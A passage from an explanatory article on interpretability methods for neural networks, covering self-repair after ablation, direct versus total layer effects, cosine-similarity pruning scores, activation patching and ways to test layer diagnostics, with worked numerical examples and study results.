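Here "own" is a unit's support that does not depend on the core neurons, and γ is its response to them. Suppose own is 0 and γ is −2. In the intact model, the unit lowers the right verdict's lead by 2. Setting λ to 0 removes this effect, which looks like 2 points of repair. Setting λ to −1 makes the core neurons favor the wrong verdict. The unit still counteracts them, so it now raises the right verdict's lead by 2. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B-it showed this pattern, with its effect changing from −2.1 to +3.9 as the intervention grew stronger.

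Of the 81 units that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the response at two settings between them, with a median error of 9% of the response's range. This is good evidence against a backup that stays inactive until the signal drops below a threshold. It is weaker evidence for an exact linear law because, as the researchers acknowledge, most smooth curves look nearly straight over a short range. They also picked units whose weights link them to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion with negative slopes may differ for other units or tasks.

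The scale also helps explain why self-repair looked so noisy. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one, so that λ is 0 at an activation of 2. Setting the activation to zero puts λ at −2, well beyond the false statement's value of −1. For another pair of statements, zero would correspond to a different λ. Zeroing a neuron is therefore a stronger intervention on some examples than on others, and the response varies with the strength of the intervention.

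Gupta and colleagues separated the sources of compensation in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Some heads copy the right name from earlier in the sentence. Others, called copy-suppression heads, push against whichever name the model is about to predict. After removing some of the copying heads, the researchers accounted for the result with an identity:

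H = D − R − B − N

H is how much the correct name's lead over the other name falls when heads are removed, and D is the direct contribution those heads had made to the lead. R is how much less the copy-suppression heads reduce that lead after the removal, B is the net change from all the other heads and feed-forward layers, and N is the effect of rescaling. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, R was 0.32 logits and B was 0.51.

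B can contain released opposition as well as true backup, because a head that moves from −0.3 to 0 adds the same amount to B as one that moves from 0 to 0.3. These results are therefore compatible with Ahmad and colleagues' account but don't confirm it.

The study's main finding is that the balance changes with model size. The table shows six Pythia models, all trained on the same data. For the last column, the researchers held the copy-suppression heads and the main backup heads at their original outputs. All figures are in logits.

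| Parameters | Contribution removed | Fall in lead | Fall with compensation blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smaller models, compensation slightly exceeded the loss, so removing heads that supported the right name increased its lead. In the three larger ones, more than half of the loss reached the output. One reason is that the larger models had less opposition to the right name that could weaken in response. Copy-suppression heads lowered the name's lead by 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest. The larger models still compensated, since blocking compensation made their leads fall much further. The leads then fell by more than the removed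 heads had contributed, so other later components were adding to the damage.

Size alone can't predict how much a model will compensate. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters made up for about a third of its loss, while the Chinchilla model of similar size made up for about 70%. But the Chinchilla result comes from a different task and involves whole layers instead of heads. All the Pythia results come from one task with sentences built from templates.

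Compensation can also occur without a deletion. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten copying heads in the smallest Pythia model to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54.

### Amplification and the credit given to late layers

A layer's direct contribution overstates how much the output depends on that layer when later layers compensate for it, and understates the dependence when later layers amplify it. In OLMo, for example, later layers amplify the small output of layer 16. McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern more generally in Chinchilla, where ablating early layers had large total effects even though those layers had almost no direct effect.

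Oskin found that the later half of the 12-layer model had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half. Yet removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, while removing the top 16 from the earlier half changed 29%. Late layers write more directly in the directions that the readout uses, so direct attribution gives them higher scores. Oskin notes that this gap does not always appear in models that other people trained.

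The comparison may still understate the importance of early layers, because a ranking by direct contribution misses components that act only through later ones. To find such components, Oskin traced which earlier components drive a given neuron or attention channel. Removing them cut its activation by two thirds, while removing the same number of random earlier components left it unchanged.

One traced prediction of the word "have" depended on an attention channel near the start of the model. This channel fed a neuron in the second-to-last layer, which fed a neuron in the last layer that promoted "have" above every other word. "Have" was not among the top 999 words that the early channel itself promoted. Direct attribution would credit the last neuron but show no connection between the early channel and the answer.

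### Errors in faster estimates

Testing every component by ablation is slow, so researchers often use a cheaper score to decide which ones to examine. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* scores heads by what they write toward the answer, and lists three ways in which such a score can differ from a head's real influence:

- Normalization changes the size of the scores from one step to the next.
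- Later attention heads may amplify or cancel what a head wrote. If they more than cancel it, even the sign of the score will be wrong.
- A later feed-forward part may turn an output that seems unrelated to the answer into one that supports it. A head that works this way can score close to zero.

A tuned lens, which is a linear correction fitted to each layer, can in principle account for the first two errors. For attention, this holds only if the later heads keep attending to the same positions. No linear correction can fully account for the nonlinear computation in feed-forward layers.

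The study checked how much these errors mattered. In Gemma-3-27B, the high-scoring heads were concentrated in layers 35 to 60, and using a tuned lens kept that pattern but added two heads from layer 11. Activation patching, which includes nonlinear effects, also found its top heads mostly in late layers of two other models. But the two methods' top ten heads had only two in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. The direct-contribution scores were therefore a poor guide to which individual heads mattered most, though they were still useful for finding an important group, since ablating the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B lowered its score on a retrieval test from 0.40 to zero.

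Gradients avoid part of this problem because they account for every path to the output, including those through later layers. Attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient to estimate the effect of swapping in the activation from another prompt. This takes only two forward passes and one backward pass for all components.

*AtP* describes how this estimate fails when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1 and the component looks a tenth as important as it is.

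The proposed remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. When it blocks a layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimates no longer cancel, which makes the component easier to detect. The average identifies components to test with actual patching, but it does not accurately measure their total effect.

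In three of the worst misses that GradDrop corrected, the ratios of direct effect to total effect were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio was 0.77 among components that had any direct effect. The first two ratios suggest strong cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third component had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between different indirect paths.

### What a direct contribution does answer

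These problems arise when people treat a direct contribution as a measure of what the output depended on. It can still accurately measure what a layer wrote toward the answer. In GELU-4L, the first-layer head did write a vector that favored "bottom", and heads in the third layer did remove most of it. It would be a mistake to consider the first head's contribution without its later removal, or to conclude that the head had used the prompt to choose the word.

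Total effects do not answer the same question any better. In the self-repair example, layer 1 supplied all 4 points of the score, and layer 2 would have supplied them only if layer 1 had been missing. Layer 1's total effect of zero correctly implies that the network could do without it, but does not reflect that it supplied the score. Rushing and Nanda point out that the "true effect" of such a component is unclear.

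Using both measurements is often more informative than choosing between them. Erasure and self-repair both give layer 1 a direct effect of 4 and a total effect of zero, but when layer 1 is deleted, layer 2's own contribution goes from −4 to 0 with erasure and from 0 to 4 with self-repair. This difference doesn't affect the decision to delete layer 1, because the output stays the same either way. It does affect the explanation of how the network reached its answer, because layer 1 supplied the whole score in the self-repair network, while layer 2 cancelled layer 1's contribution in the erasure network.

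## Testing layer diagnostics by removing or replacing layers

Most layer diagnostics are quick estimates of quantities that take longer to measure. Researchers check a diagnostic by changing the network, rerunning it and comparing the outcome with the estimate. They can remove one layer or many, keep only a few parts, or copy internal states from one run into another. These tests measure different things, so a diagnostic can predict the results of one well and another badly.

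### Removing one layer

The simplest test is to skip each layer in turn and measure how the output changes. Hinostroza and colleagues measure the change with a score that allows for guessing:

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (full accuracy − chance)

Suppose a model answers 65% of four-option questions correctly, but only 45% without a certain layer. Chance is 25%, so removing the layer reduces the model's margin over chance from 40 points to 20, and the layer's relevance is 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. The formula treats any accuracy below chance as chance, so relevance can't exceed 1. Relevance is negative when removing the layer improves accuracy.

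A large fall in accuracy after a layer is removed is good evidence that the trained network needed that layer for the examples tested, but the result may not hold for other examples. Removing block 14 of OLMo cut accuracy by about 41% on a set of math problems and by about 1% on a set of coding problems. Removing block 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on the math problems and lowered it by about 6% on the coding problems.

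Accuracy can also stay the same while many answers change, because gains and losses cancel. Counting changed outputs avoids this problem. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) measures importance by the share of output tokens that change. Removing one attention head from the first layer changed 15% of output tokens in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and about 5% in a 7-billion-parameter one. However, a changed token may affect only the wording of an answer.

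Removing a layer can also give later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Suppose one layer adds 5 to some entry of the running vector on every input, and the next layer subtracts 5. The first layer's output carries no information about the input, but removing it leaves that entry 5 too low, which could disrupt everything that follows. Replacing the output with its average, 5, would leave the prediction unchanged.

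Replacing a layer's output with its average can also give later layers a value they never normally receive. For example, if a layer outputs 5 on half of all inputs and −5 on the other half, its average output is 0. Using the layer's output from another example gives a realistic value, but it may not fit the rest of the current example. Sarpong and Commey describe similar options for methods that score input features, and recommend that studies report which one they used.

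The choice of replacement matters more for some tests than for others. When Oskin removed the components with the largest contributions, the share of predictions that changed differed by at most seven percentage points whether the replacements were zeros, averages or outputs from other inputs. In the test on Qwen3-4B-Base that kept 67 heads and replaced the rest with averages, however, the kept heads looked no better than random ones when the averages came from ordinary text.

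### Cosine similarity against removal

Engineers often estimate a layer's importance from how much it changes the direction of the running vector. The usual score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the layer's input and output, averaged over many tokens. A score of 0 means the layer left the direction unchanged. This score is much faster to calculate than removal effects. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B, choosing the layers took an average of 8.6 minutes with cosine similarity and 4.6 hours with their accuracy score.

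They compared the cosine score with the change in accuracy after removing each of the 28 middle layers of three models, using ten datasets. The correlation was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. A negative correlation is expected, since removing a layer that turns the vector more should lower accuracy more. But the relationship is weak, as a straight-line fit to the cosine score would account for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in accuracy (the squared correlations). The comparison left out the first two and last two layers, which clearly matter, and including them might have strengthened the correlations.

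The study also reports that cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This figure is less informative than it seems, because a random ranking of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time, and even a good measure would often miss the exact rank. By the study's definition, cosine similarity made a substantial error in 53.6% of cases.

They also prove that the cosine score can fail completely. For any labeled dataset without repeated inputs, there is a transformer that answers every example correctly but gets every example wrong when its lowest-scoring layer is removed. That layer's score can be arbitrarily close to zero. The construction requires a later layer that amplifies a small change and some directions in the running vector that don't affect the answer.

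In a simple example with a two-entry vector, the first entry determines the margin and the second has no effect on it. A layer receives (0, 10) and writes 0.1 into the first entry, which gives the layer a cosine score of about 0.00005. The next layer multiplies the first entry by 100, so the margin becomes 10. Without the 0.1, the margin would be 0. Other layers could get much higher scores by changing the second entry, without affecting the answer. The proof establishes only that such networks exist, but layer 16 of OLMo seems to be a milder case in a trained model.

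Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, tested another score that takes little compute. They measured how much each layer shrinks or enlarges a small error in its input, and removed the layers that changed the error's size least. With eight layers removed, this ranking gave 1.6 times lower perplexity than ranking by cosine similarity, but the cosine ranking preserved more accuracy on downstream tasks. The better diagnostic therefore depended on the outcome measured, and a blend of the two did best.

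Directly measuring the effect of removing layers doesn't guarantee a better ranking either. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B and tested it on eight benchmarks, where the intact model averaged 70.0%. When they chose the layers separately for each benchmark, using its training questions, the pruned model averaged 67.5% with the accuracy ranking and 59.5% with the cosine ranking. When they chose one set of layers for all the benchmarks, the accuracy ranking gave 65.0% using a mixture of training questions from all eight, but only 50.2% using C4, a collection of web text. The cosine ranking gave about 60% whatever data they used.

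### Whether late layers matter less

Removal tests support some broad claims about depth but complicate others. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the length of each layer's output relative to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. This ratio dropped sharply near the middle of the model and rose again only in the last few layers. Some decline with depth would occur even without learning, because at the start of training every component's output has the same expected length, while the stream grows as layers add to it.

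They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed them much less than skipping one in the first half. When they skipped layers only for the earlier part of a text and measured the effect on the rest, most layers in the second half of the network again made little difference. These removal tests agree with the diagnostic.

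However, late layers mattered about as much as early ones for the token the model was about to predict. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mostly refines the probabilities for the next token, with each layer working largely independently of the others. The small outputs of late layers matched their small effect on other layers but understated their effect on the current prediction. The main results come from ten math problems and use the largest change found in any of them, so they may overstate the typical effect of skipping a layer.

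The same study tested whether harder problems make a model use more of its depth. The researchers calculated an average layer position, giving more weight to layers with larger effects on later tokens. This average did not rise with the difficulty of math problems or with the number of steps in factual questions. They also fitted linear maps from the internal states of a small Qwen 2.5 model to those of a larger one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model had spread similar computations over more layers. But small models they trained from scratch on math did use more depth for later steps, so transformers can learn to use depth this way.

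### Removing several layers

Removing layers one at a time can fail to identify layers that duplicate each other's function. Basu and colleagues found that, for 21 of LLaMA-2-7B's 32 layers, removing the layer alone raised perplexity by less than 0.5 points. Removing eight layers together raised perplexity sharply, to 14.2, even when they chose the layers using the best ranking they tried.

Testing every combination is impractical, since there are about 10.5 million ways to choose eight layers out of 32. Hinostroza and colleagues instead remove the least relevant layer, measure the rest again and repeat. They remeasure because removing one layer can change how important the others are. The procedure never restores a layer, so it can still miss the best combination.

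Ranked deletion tests the diagnostic itself. Researchers rank a network's components by the diagnostic, remove the highest-ranked ones as a group and rerun the network. Removing enough components of any kind causes some damage, so they compare the result with removing the same number at random. Oskin did this with the feed-forward units and attention channels active at the position of a prediction. Removing the 128 highest-ranked components changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 random ones changed at most 5%.

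Oskin also measured the smallest number of top-ranked components whose removal changed the answer. The median was 13, in a model with 46,080 components. The test removes components as a group, so it does not show that each one is necessary. On some predictions, removing the top-ranked components never changed the answer.

Removing 4, 16 and 64 components lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42%, 50% and 47% of the sum of their contributions, respectively, because the remaining components compensated for the rest. The ranking therefore identified important components but overstated the effect of removing them.

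To test whether removing components affects the predicted token more than other tokens, Oskin divided the fall in the predicted token's logit by the average absolute change in all the other logits. With 64 components removed, the ratio was 5.5 when they were ranked by signed contribution, 3.2 by absolute contribution and 2.7 by activation size. The low ratio for absolute contribution makes sense because some of the largest components oppose the predicted token, and removing them can raise its logit.

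Many engineers retrain a model after removing layers, which makes ranked deletion a much weaker test. After Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers and retrained the model briefly, a random choice of layers did nearly as well as a careful one. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the accuracy ranking scored 60.5 and the cosine ranking 59.6. With half the layers removed, the accuracy ranking scored 42.2, the cosine ranking 31.2 and random choices 20.5. The researchers used the test set to decide when to stop retraining, so all these scores are probably a little high.

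*Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) reports a similar result for a robot-control model whose language part has 18 blocks. The intact model succeeded on 91.7% of tasks. After nine blocks were removed and the model was retrained, the average success rate was between 88.0% and 94.2%, depending on the ranking used to choose the blocks. With only one block left, the success rate was still 84.4% under one ranking. A retrained network may have learned to do without a layer that the original relied on, so these results are a poor guide to which layers the original model used.

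### Keeping only a few components

The opposite test keeps a small set of components, removes the rest and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. If it does, the set is sufficient for that answer. The components with the largest contributions often fail this test because they depend on inputs from components that were removed.

Oskin's search for sufficient sets allows for this. It starts with the components whose removal changes the answer and sets every other component at that position to zero. If the model no longer gives the same token, the search finds the kept component whose output has fallen furthest below normal and adds the components that supply it. It repeats this until the model gives the original token again, then removes any components the set doesn't need.

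For 12% of predictions, the model gave the same token with nothing kept at that position, so Oskin excluded them. For 115 of the others, the search found a set of components sufficient to reproduce the token, with a median size of eight. Eight random components never reproduced the token, and the eight with the largest contributions did so 7% of the time. In twelve models that other people had trained, the typical set had between 2 and 16 components.

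These sets do not necessarily contain the components that produced the answer in the intact model. When Oskin started from a random set, the search succeeded almost as often, and about half of the resulting pairs of sets shared at least half their members. But a fifth of the pairs had no members in common. For those predictions, the model has at least two separate ways to produce the same token, and the test can't determine which one the model normally uses. The components are also sufficient only at one position, since the rest of the text passes through the whole model as usual.

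Setting nearly all components to zero is an extreme intervention, so Oskin also tried replacing the removed components with a fixed linear function of the state each layer receives. This is a more natural replacement because the function accounts for about three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream. A simpler search than the one above found sets with a median of 18 components using the linear function and 16 using zeros, so the sets are not small just because the removed components were set to zero.

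Removing components can also raise an answer's probability above its value in the full model. Jantsch and colleagues kept only the heads and neurons that their target-propagation method ranked highest in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence, keeping a tiny share of the components raised the right name's probability to over 140% of its original value. The probability fell again as they restored components that lowered it. A small set of components can therefore pass the test partly because the test removes others that would reduce the answer's probability.

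In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test, in which removing any combination of supposedly unimportant parts must preserve the output, even if the combination is chosen to do as much damage as possible. In the earlier seven-component example, the largest component passes the ordinary test because it gives the full score by itself. It fails the stricter test because the score falls to −2 when only the three negative components are kept with it.

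Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a small four-layer language model into simple parts and trained the split to meet this requirement. There are too many combinations of parts to check one by one, so they search for damaging ones. Passing the test is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that the remaining parts are unimportant.

### Restoring states with activation patching

Activation patching tests where a network's answer changes between two inputs. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, applied it to language models that could solve a math problem but failed when the text contained typos, scanning errors or similar noise. The procedure was:

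1. Run the model on the clean text and save its internal states.
2. Run it on the noisy text, but replace the state at one layer with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers respond, and count how many of the failed problems the model now solves.

The researchers replaced the states at every layer to measure the most that patching can recover, and inserted random noise as a second control to measure how often an answer recovers by chance. They treated results as confirmed only if the first control recovered at least 80% of the failed problems. Of their five main models, Phi-3.5 reached 100% and Llama-3-8B reached 90%, while the other three stayed below 80%.

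They then compared patching with a simpler diagnostic that measures how far the noise rotates each layer's average internal state. Patching tended to help less at layers where the noise rotated the state more, with a rank correlation between −0.72 and −0.88 in the two confirmed models. It worked best in early layers (1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and layer 1 in Llama-3-8B).

These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Neighboring layers have similar values, so the researchers estimate that each model's layers amount to only 3 to 5 independent observations. With five, even a rank correlation of −0.9 would not reach the usual 5% significance level, so their reported p-value below 0.001 is hard to accept. In Llama-3-8B, divergence grows with depth while the benefit of patching shrinks, and any two smooth trends in opposite directions would give a strong negative correlation. Phi-3.5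 doesn't fit this explanation as easily, because noise also strongly affects its early layers.

The correlation was positive (0.39) in Gemma-2-9B, one of the models that missed the 80% threshold. Its patching results may be unreliable, as the researchers suggest, but excluding it leaves only two models. The study provides good evidence that divergence is not a substitute for patching, but weaker evidence that the two are generally inversely related.

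Labiosa and colleagues also tested whether either diagnostic showed where to repair the model. They trained adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights, on groups of about five neighboring layers. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on noisy math problems.

| Layers with an adapter | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
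| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| Early middle | −5.3 | −7.8 | – |
| Middle | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| Late middle | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Deepest | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Adapters in the early layers, where patching worked best, made the models worse. Adapters were safest in the deepest layers, although the gains there were tiny. The researchers say that adapters did the most damage in the layers the diagnostics pointed to, but this is only partly true of patching. In Phi-3.5, adapters in the two groups that cover layers 1 to 8 did much less harm than those in the middle layers.

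The difference between restoring and repairing makes sense because patching inserts the exact clean state for each problem, whereas an adapter never has that state and must learn one correction for all inputs, including clean ones. Changing an early layer also affects every layer after it. The damage was much smaller on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because errors have less chance to build up in a short answer.

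The scoring method can also distort such tests. An earlier version of the experiment cut off the models' answers after 100 tokens and scored unfinished ones as empty. One adapter appeared to raise accuracy by 7.3 points, mainly because it shortened the answers. When the models had enough tokens to finish their answers, the same adapter lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

### Comparing rankings

A common way to summarize these tests is to rank all layers or components by the diagnostic and again by the measured effect, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relationship. The result can depend heavily on which components the comparison includes.

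Jantsch and colleagues compared target propagation with activation patching on all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 200 examples of the name-completion task. The rank correlation was 0.39 over all heads but 0.905 among the heads that had a real effect. About 900 heads had almost no effect, so their order by measured effect was mostly noise.

The higher figure is more relevant for someone who wants to know which of the important heads matter most. However, it leaves out any head that scored highly without having a real effect, and nobody would know which heads to leave out before patching. The overlap between the two top-20 lists partly addresses this concern, since they shared 14 heads (70%) and two random lists would usually share none or one. This is good agreement for a method that needs only one forward and one backward pass, though the comparison covers a single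 task and model.

*LAYA* (Vessio, 2025) makes a similar comparison for networks whose output stage combines the internal states of all layers in a weighted sum. The output stage calculates the weights for each image, and they serve as importance scores. Vessio masked each layer in turn and measured the fall in the network's confidence. The table gives the average rank correlation between that fall and each score.

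| Dataset | Layers | LAYA weights | Integrated gradients | Fixed weights | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 3 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Best Artworks (painting styles) | 12 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.34 | −0.01 |

The first two correlations involve only three layers, which have six possible orders. On CIFAR-10, fixed weights, the same for every image, did better than LAYA's because the last layer almost always mattered most. A high correlation on that dataset is therefore little evidence that the scores explain individual predictions. On clothing images, LAYA's weights did much better than fixed ones, which is stronger evidence.

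Vessio's test also masked a layer only in the output stage, so later layers still received that layer's output. The test therefore compares the weights with each layer's direct effect, not its total effect.

### A worked protocol

The three-block example shows how to use these measurements together. Suppose, as before, that block 2 gives A 2 points instead of 1 when block 1 is missing. Suppose also that block 3 gives A nothing and B 1.6 when only block 2 is missing. The first step is to record the class scores with all the blocks running, then rerun the network with different blocks removed:

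| Blocks running | Class A | Class B | Class C | A's lead over its closest rival | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | A |
| 2 and 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| 1 and 3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 | −0.1 | B |
| 1 and 2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | A |
| 1 only | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | A |
| 2 only | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | A |

Removing blocks 1, 2 and 3 one at a time lowers A's score by 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5 points, but only blocks 1 and 2 increase A's lead over B. Removing block 1 cuts that lead from 1.0 to 0.5 points, and removing block 2 changes the answer to B. Removing block 3 raises the lead to 1.5 points because B's score falls by more than A's.

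The diagnostic's block margins of 1.5, 0 and −0.5 rank block 1 first, but the measured falls in A's lead after each removal are 0.5, 1.1 and −0.5, which rank block 2 first. The rank correlation is 0.5, even though the diagnostic gives a margin of 0 to block 2, the only block whose removal changes the answer. The margin bound doesn't single out block 2 either. Each removal moved at least one score by 1 point or more, so the bound allows a flip in all three cases.

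The last two rows show that block 1 alone and block 2 alone are each sufficient for answer A. A stricter test requires A to win in every row that includes the block. Block 1 fails because the answer changes to B when blocks 1 and 3 run without block 2. Only block 2 passes, so A depends most on block 2, even though that block's margin is zero.

One input can't establish how the network behaves in general, so the single removals need repeating on a full test set. Here are invented results for 1,000 images, of which the full network classifies 800 correctly:

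| Block removed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer | All flips | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 38 | 22 | 100 | 79.8% |
| 2 | 150 | 20 | 30 | 200 | 67.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 15 | 80.2% |

Blocks 1 and 3 look equally dispensable when judged only by accuracy, but removing block 1 changes almost seven times as many answers as removing block 3. An engineer who only needs about 80% accuracy could delete either one, but someone explaining individual predictions should treat block 1 as important for the 100 images whose answers changed when it was removed.

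The removals are also worth repeating with each block's output replaced by its average across images. If this reduced block 2's flips from 200 to 20, most of the original flips would have come from losing that constant average rather than what block 2 computed about each image.
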